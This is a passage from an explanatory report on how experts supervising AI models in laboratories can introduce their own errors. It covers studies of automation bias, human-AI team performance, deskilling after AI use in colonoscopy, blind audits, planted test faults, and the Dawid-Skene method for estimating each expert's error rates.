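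5. Repeat the experiment independently. Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026), in *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, carried out every recipe in two parallel trials. For one compound, the same written plan succeeded in one trial and failed in the other, and they could not tell why. A single trial would have given a misleading answer whichever way it went.

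Repeating an experiment cannot expose an error that every attempt shares. If the A-Lab had made Mg₃NiO₄ ten more times, it would probably have produced the same disordered oxide, and its software could have made the same mistake each time. For the tin compound, even a careful crystallographer would need a measurement other than ordinary X-ray diffraction.

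## Keeping the expert's own errors out of the results

Outside crystallographers corrected many of the A-Lab's claims, but expert supervision can also make results worse. Experts may choose unrepresentative experiments, accept a model's wrong answers or reject its right ones. They may also lose the skill they need to supervise well.

### Choosing familiar experiments

Chemists make some metal oxides by heating the ingredients in water under pressure with an amine, a nitrogen-containing organic molecule that shapes the crystal. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) found 5,010 of these materials in a public database of crystal structures (*Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*). Chemists had used 415 amines to make them, but the 70 most popular accounted for 79% of the structures.

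Jia and colleagues found no sign that popular amines work better. They bought 55 amines, 27 popular and 28 unpopular or absent from the database, and tried each with about ten randomly chosen recipes. They got a good crystal at least once from 17 of the popular amines (63%) and 21 of the others (75%), a difference that could easily be chance. The popular amines weren't significantly cheaper either. Laboratory notebooks showed a similar habit in the choice of reaction conditions. Three students had run 557 reactions over three years, nearly all at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe.

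Jia and colleagues then trained one set of models on reactions that people had chosen and another on random reactions. Both datasets covered the same 37 amines, so only the reaction conditions differed. They tested the models on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines.

| | Trained on human choices | Trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Accuracy of the best model | 69% | 79% |
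| Successful reactions correctly predicted | 46% | 85% |

Only 41 of the 110 test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on human choices did little better. It predicted failure for all 23 reactions on which the two models disagreed, but 16 of them succeeded.

The test reactions were also random, which favours the model trained on random reactions. The gap might be smaller for the kinds of recipe chemists usually choose. In a follow-up, Jia and colleagues carried out reactions that one model predicted would succeed and the other predicted would fail. For the two amines where each model predicted successes that the other didn't, the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 compared with 12. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions,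 and at least one reaction worked for each amine. A laboratory looking for new materials would probably prefer the model trained on random reactions, since the laboratory needs predictions about untried conditions.

Choosing experiments at random still requires an expert. Jia and colleagues recommend listing all the options, ruling out those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and choosing at random from the rest. Their own random recipes were more often close to the published one, so chemical knowledge still shaped the search. A laboratory that wants to keep some of its experts' choices could reserve one experiment in five for random selection.

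### Following the machine

The best evidence on automation bias among experts comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each scan came with a suggested rating, presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

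| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the system.

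Examining a microscope image for a crack is a similar task, so laboratory experts are probably prone to the same error. The size of the effect may be very different, because a materials scientist can often repeat a measurement or use another instrument, and usually has more time than a radiologist with a list of patients.

Automation bias is especially damaging in an audit sample, because the expert's labels are supposed to be independent of the model. In the microscope laboratory's audit, 25 of the 100 images scored 0.95 had no defect. If the expert had seen the scores and accepted 10 of those 25 as defective, the audit would have found defects in 85% of these images instead of 75%, making the classifier look better than it was. The error would have carried over into the recalibration and the corrected estimate of the defect rate, and the laboratory would have had no sign of it.

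People can also make the opposite mistake. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, studied an eight-month forecasting tournament in which some participants could see a machine's forecast. They assumed that

final forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × machine forecast,

and estimated people's own beliefs from a group that saw no machine forecasts. The average α was 0.86. Someone who thought an event 40% likely and saw a machine forecast of 80% would therefore typically have moved only to about 46%. Abeliuk and colleagues also found that forecasters tended to favour machine forecasts that agreed with what they already believed.

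Telling experts to trust the model less could therefore help some of them and make others perform worse. It is better to measure how each expert responds to the model's right and wrong suggestions.

### When the pair does worse than one member alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments to test whether people and AI systems do better together than either does alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

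They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread in performance. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
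| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually performed better with AI's help, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved results when the human was better alone and worsened them when the AI was.

An expert who reviews the answers of a more accurate model can make the results worse. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an expert answers 75% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 30% of the questions, and the model is right in three quarters of those cases. The expert must therefore pick the right answer in three quarters of the disagreements just to match the model's accuracy. If the expert picks at random, the pair's accuracy falls to 82.5%. An expert who is more accurate than the model can keep their own accuracy by ignoring its advice,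 so any good use of the advice is a gain.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite experiments with the same design but different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and the two together reached 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its help.

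The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). They did slightly better when creating something such as text or images (g = 0.19), though this gain could be chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the cases, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments gave each partner separate parts of the task. Pairs in those experiments did better on average than the better partner alone, but this could also be chance.

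A laboratory can apply these results by measuring how well the expert and the model each perform alone before combining them. If the model is clearly better at routine images, the expert should not review every answer it gives. If the expert is better at a particular kind of image, the laboratory can assign those images to the expert.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that these experiments underestimate what people can do. In the typical experiment, participants were given about 30 cases in one session and never told the right answers, so they had little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions with such feedback.

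Berger and colleagues reanalysed all 74 papers. Human-AI pairs averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, relative to the better partner working alone, although the evidence for a difference was weak. The difference was clearer when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers, where the averages were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Telling experts the right answers is still worth trying, as it takes little effort once a test result is available.

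### Losing practice

An expert who relies on a model may get worse at working without it. The main evidence is also medical. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but switched it off on some days.

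Before the AI system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months or so afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish the cause. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients were slightly younger in the second period. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor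 of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might be responsible.

Another result suggests a cause other than lost skill. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it in the first period. AI normally raises detection, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed, though the difference could be due to chance.

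A later study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar system. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
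|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range for the odds ratio between the first and last periods was 0.76 to 1.12, so a modest loss is possible, but a fall as large as the Polish one (an odds ratio of 0.69) looks unlikely.

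The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking the AI away altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss might fade once people have to manage without help. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, is also reassuring. A critical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

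This evidence applies only loosely to laboratories, because a doctor has to find a growth while moving a camera through the bowel, whereas a microscopist can go back to a stored image. But a laboratory expert who uses the model most days and audits it occasionally is in much the same position as the Polish doctors. It would be sensible to measure how well the expert works alone before introducing the model, and to repeat the test every few months. Regular sessions without the model might also preserve skill, but this has not been tested.

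### How correcting a model changes people's opinion of it

Supervision can also distort an expert's view of the model. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked 107 online workers to check a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also corrected the boxes. The system was 80% accurate in all three rounds and never learned from the corrections.

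People who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. Honeycutt and colleagues state in their abstract that giving feedback also lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. An earlier study by the same team found both effects.

Across all the groups, estimates of the system's accuracy fell from the first round to the last. In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students checked a system that sorted textbook passages by subject and highlighted the most relevant words. This time estimates rose, although the accuracy was again constant. Whether people gave feedback, and what kind, made no significant difference. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the results differed because mistakes about faces are obvious and easy to remember, whereas the choice of relevant words is partly a matter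 of opinion. This explanation is uncertain because the tasks also differed in other ways.

None of the participants was supervising a scientific model, but the practical lesson is that an expert's impression that retraining has helped, or that the model is getting worse, is poor evidence. The laboratory should compare the old and new models on audit labels that neither was trained on.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

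The most direct protection against following the machine is to hide its answer at first:

1. The screen shows the image without the model's score.
2. The expert gives an answer and a probability, and the software saves them.
3. The software reveals the score.
4. The expert may change the answer, and the software keeps both versions.

For an audit sample, the laboratory should stop after the second step. For a handover, it can use the final answer.

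Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach with 199 online participants. One version asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion, and others made people wait for it or request it. As a group, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than simply adding explanations did. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a laboratory may have to require them. The test involved everyday decisions, and experts may react differently.

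Keeping both answers also shows whether the model is helping. Suppose an expert changes 30 answers after seeing the scores, and later measurements show that 18 changes were improvements and 12 were mistakes. The model helped overall, but the 12 mistakes are worth examining together. If most involve the same kind of image, the laboratory could hide the model's scores for those images.

### Blind audits

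In a blind audit, an expert relabels a random selection of cases without seeing the model's answer or the earlier label. The software should mix these cases into the ordinary work so that the expert doesn't take special care over them. It should also hide anything that hints at the hoped-for result, such as which furnace produced a sample.

Relabelling gives a rough measure of carelessness. Suppose an expert labels 100 images twice, a month apart, and gives different answers for 12. If mistakes in the two readings are independent and equally common, the error rate e satisfies

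2e(1 − e) = 0.12,

so e is about 6%. This counts only inconsistent mistakes. An expert who always mistakes scratches for defects will make the same error twice, and finding it takes a second expert or a better measurement. The second expert should preferably have trained elsewhere.

Blinding is standard in drug trials, and the experts who checked the statements in Kosmos's reports worked without seeing its code. Routine blinding in the supervision of scientific models is mainly a recommendation based on experience in other fields.

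### Planted faults

Faults planted to test a laboratory's checks can also measure its expert's attention. Similarly, airport software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. In 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo teams secretly added a false gravitational-wave signal to the data. Their colleagues found it, analysed it and prepared a paper before learning that it was a test.

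The method needs some care:

1. Someone other than the expert chooses the faults and keeps a list of them.
2. The planted images look like ordinary ones and arrive at unpredictable times.
3. The laboratory tells the expert that such tests take place, but not when.
4. Someone removes the planted images before any analysis or retraining.

If the expert catches 18 of 20 planted faults in January and 12 of 20 in June, the drop may be due to declining attention or to chance. With no real change, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 15. The laboratory should plant more faults before concluding that attention has declined.

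Planting also makes faults more common, which may change how well people find them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for objects in artificial images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. If the same holds in a laboratory, frequent planting will overstate the expert's usual vigilance, though it may also help the expert catch real faults. Pesenti and colleagues found the opposite in their galaxy study, where people recognised smooth galaxies best when those were rare. The effect seems to depend on the task, so a laboratory can't assume that either result applies to its own images.

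### Combining several experts

When several experts label the same images, the simplest way to combine their labels is a majority vote, but this works badly if one expert is much better than the others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each expert's error rates from the labels without knowing the right answers.

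Suppose three experts separately label the laboratory's 1,000 images scored 0.65, half of which are defective. Anna finds 90% of defects and wrongly reports one in 5% of sound images. Ben and Carla each find 60% and wrongly report one in 30%. Nobody knows these figures yet. On average, the votes would be as follows:

| Who reports a defect | Images | Actually defective |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 164 | 162 |
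| Anna and one other | 227 | 216 |
| Anna alone | 84 | 72 |
| Ben and Carla, but not Anna | 61 | 18 |
| Ben alone or Carla alone | 223 | 24 |
| Nobody | 241 | 8 |

The laboratory sees only the first two columns. Dawid and Skene's method uses them in four steps:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the right answers.
2. Calculate each expert's error rates as if those answers were true. At this point, Anna appears to find 87% of defects, and Ben and Carla 75% each.
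3. Use Bayes' theorem to work out the probability of a defect in each image from the votes and the error rates.
4. Recalculate the error rates, counting each image according to its probability. Repeat the third and fourth steps until the figures stop changing.

After many repetitions, the estimates settle at the true rates. The method can identify Anna as the best of the three because she agrees with each of the others on 63% of the images, while Ben and Carla agree with each other on only 55%.

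For an image in which only Anna reports a defect, the odds are then

1 × (0.90/0.05) × (0.40/0.70)² = 5.9,

a probability of about 85%. A majority vote would have called the image sound. Over all 1,000 images, the majority vote makes about 160 errors and the new probabilities about 75. Anna alone would also make 75, because her vote always decides the yes-or-no answer here. The other two are still useful, since without them the laboratory could not have discovered how good she is. Their votes also sharpen the probabilities, which the laboratory can use as soft labels for retraining.

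Dawid and Skene assumed that the experts' errors are independent once the right answer is known. If Ben and Carla learned from the same teacher and mistake the same scratches for defects, their agreement will make them look reliable, and the method may give their labels more weight than Anna's. Checking some images with a better instrument would reveal their shared mistake. With only a few dozen shared images, the estimated error rates will also be very uncertain.

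Researchers have widely used the method to combine labels from online workers. It is less useful to laboratories with two or three experts, and with only two, it usually cannot determine which expert is right when they disagree.

### Scoring the expert's own calibration

Experts can be overconfident too. If they give a probability with each label, the laboratory can check those probabilities with a reliability table, just as it checks the classifier's scores. It can also use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of a defect and the outcome (1 for a defect, 0 for none). A lower score is better.

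Suppose an expert gives 40 images a 90% chance of being defective, and a better microscope finds defects in 30. The Brier score is

0.75 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.25 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.21.

If the expert had said 75% each time, the score would have been 0.19. Experts get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe, so exaggerating doesn't help them.

Some evidence suggests that such scores identify people who use machine advice well. Abeliuk and colleagues scored their forecasters on 126 separate questions that had no machine forecast. On questions that did have one, only the higher-scoring half tended to rely on it when it could be expected to do well. The questions were political and economic, so scoring laboratory experts this way is reasonable but untested.

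The laboratory should show experts their scores and the correct answers. If the experts remain overconfident, it can recalibrate their stated probabilities, provided it has enough cases to do so fairly.
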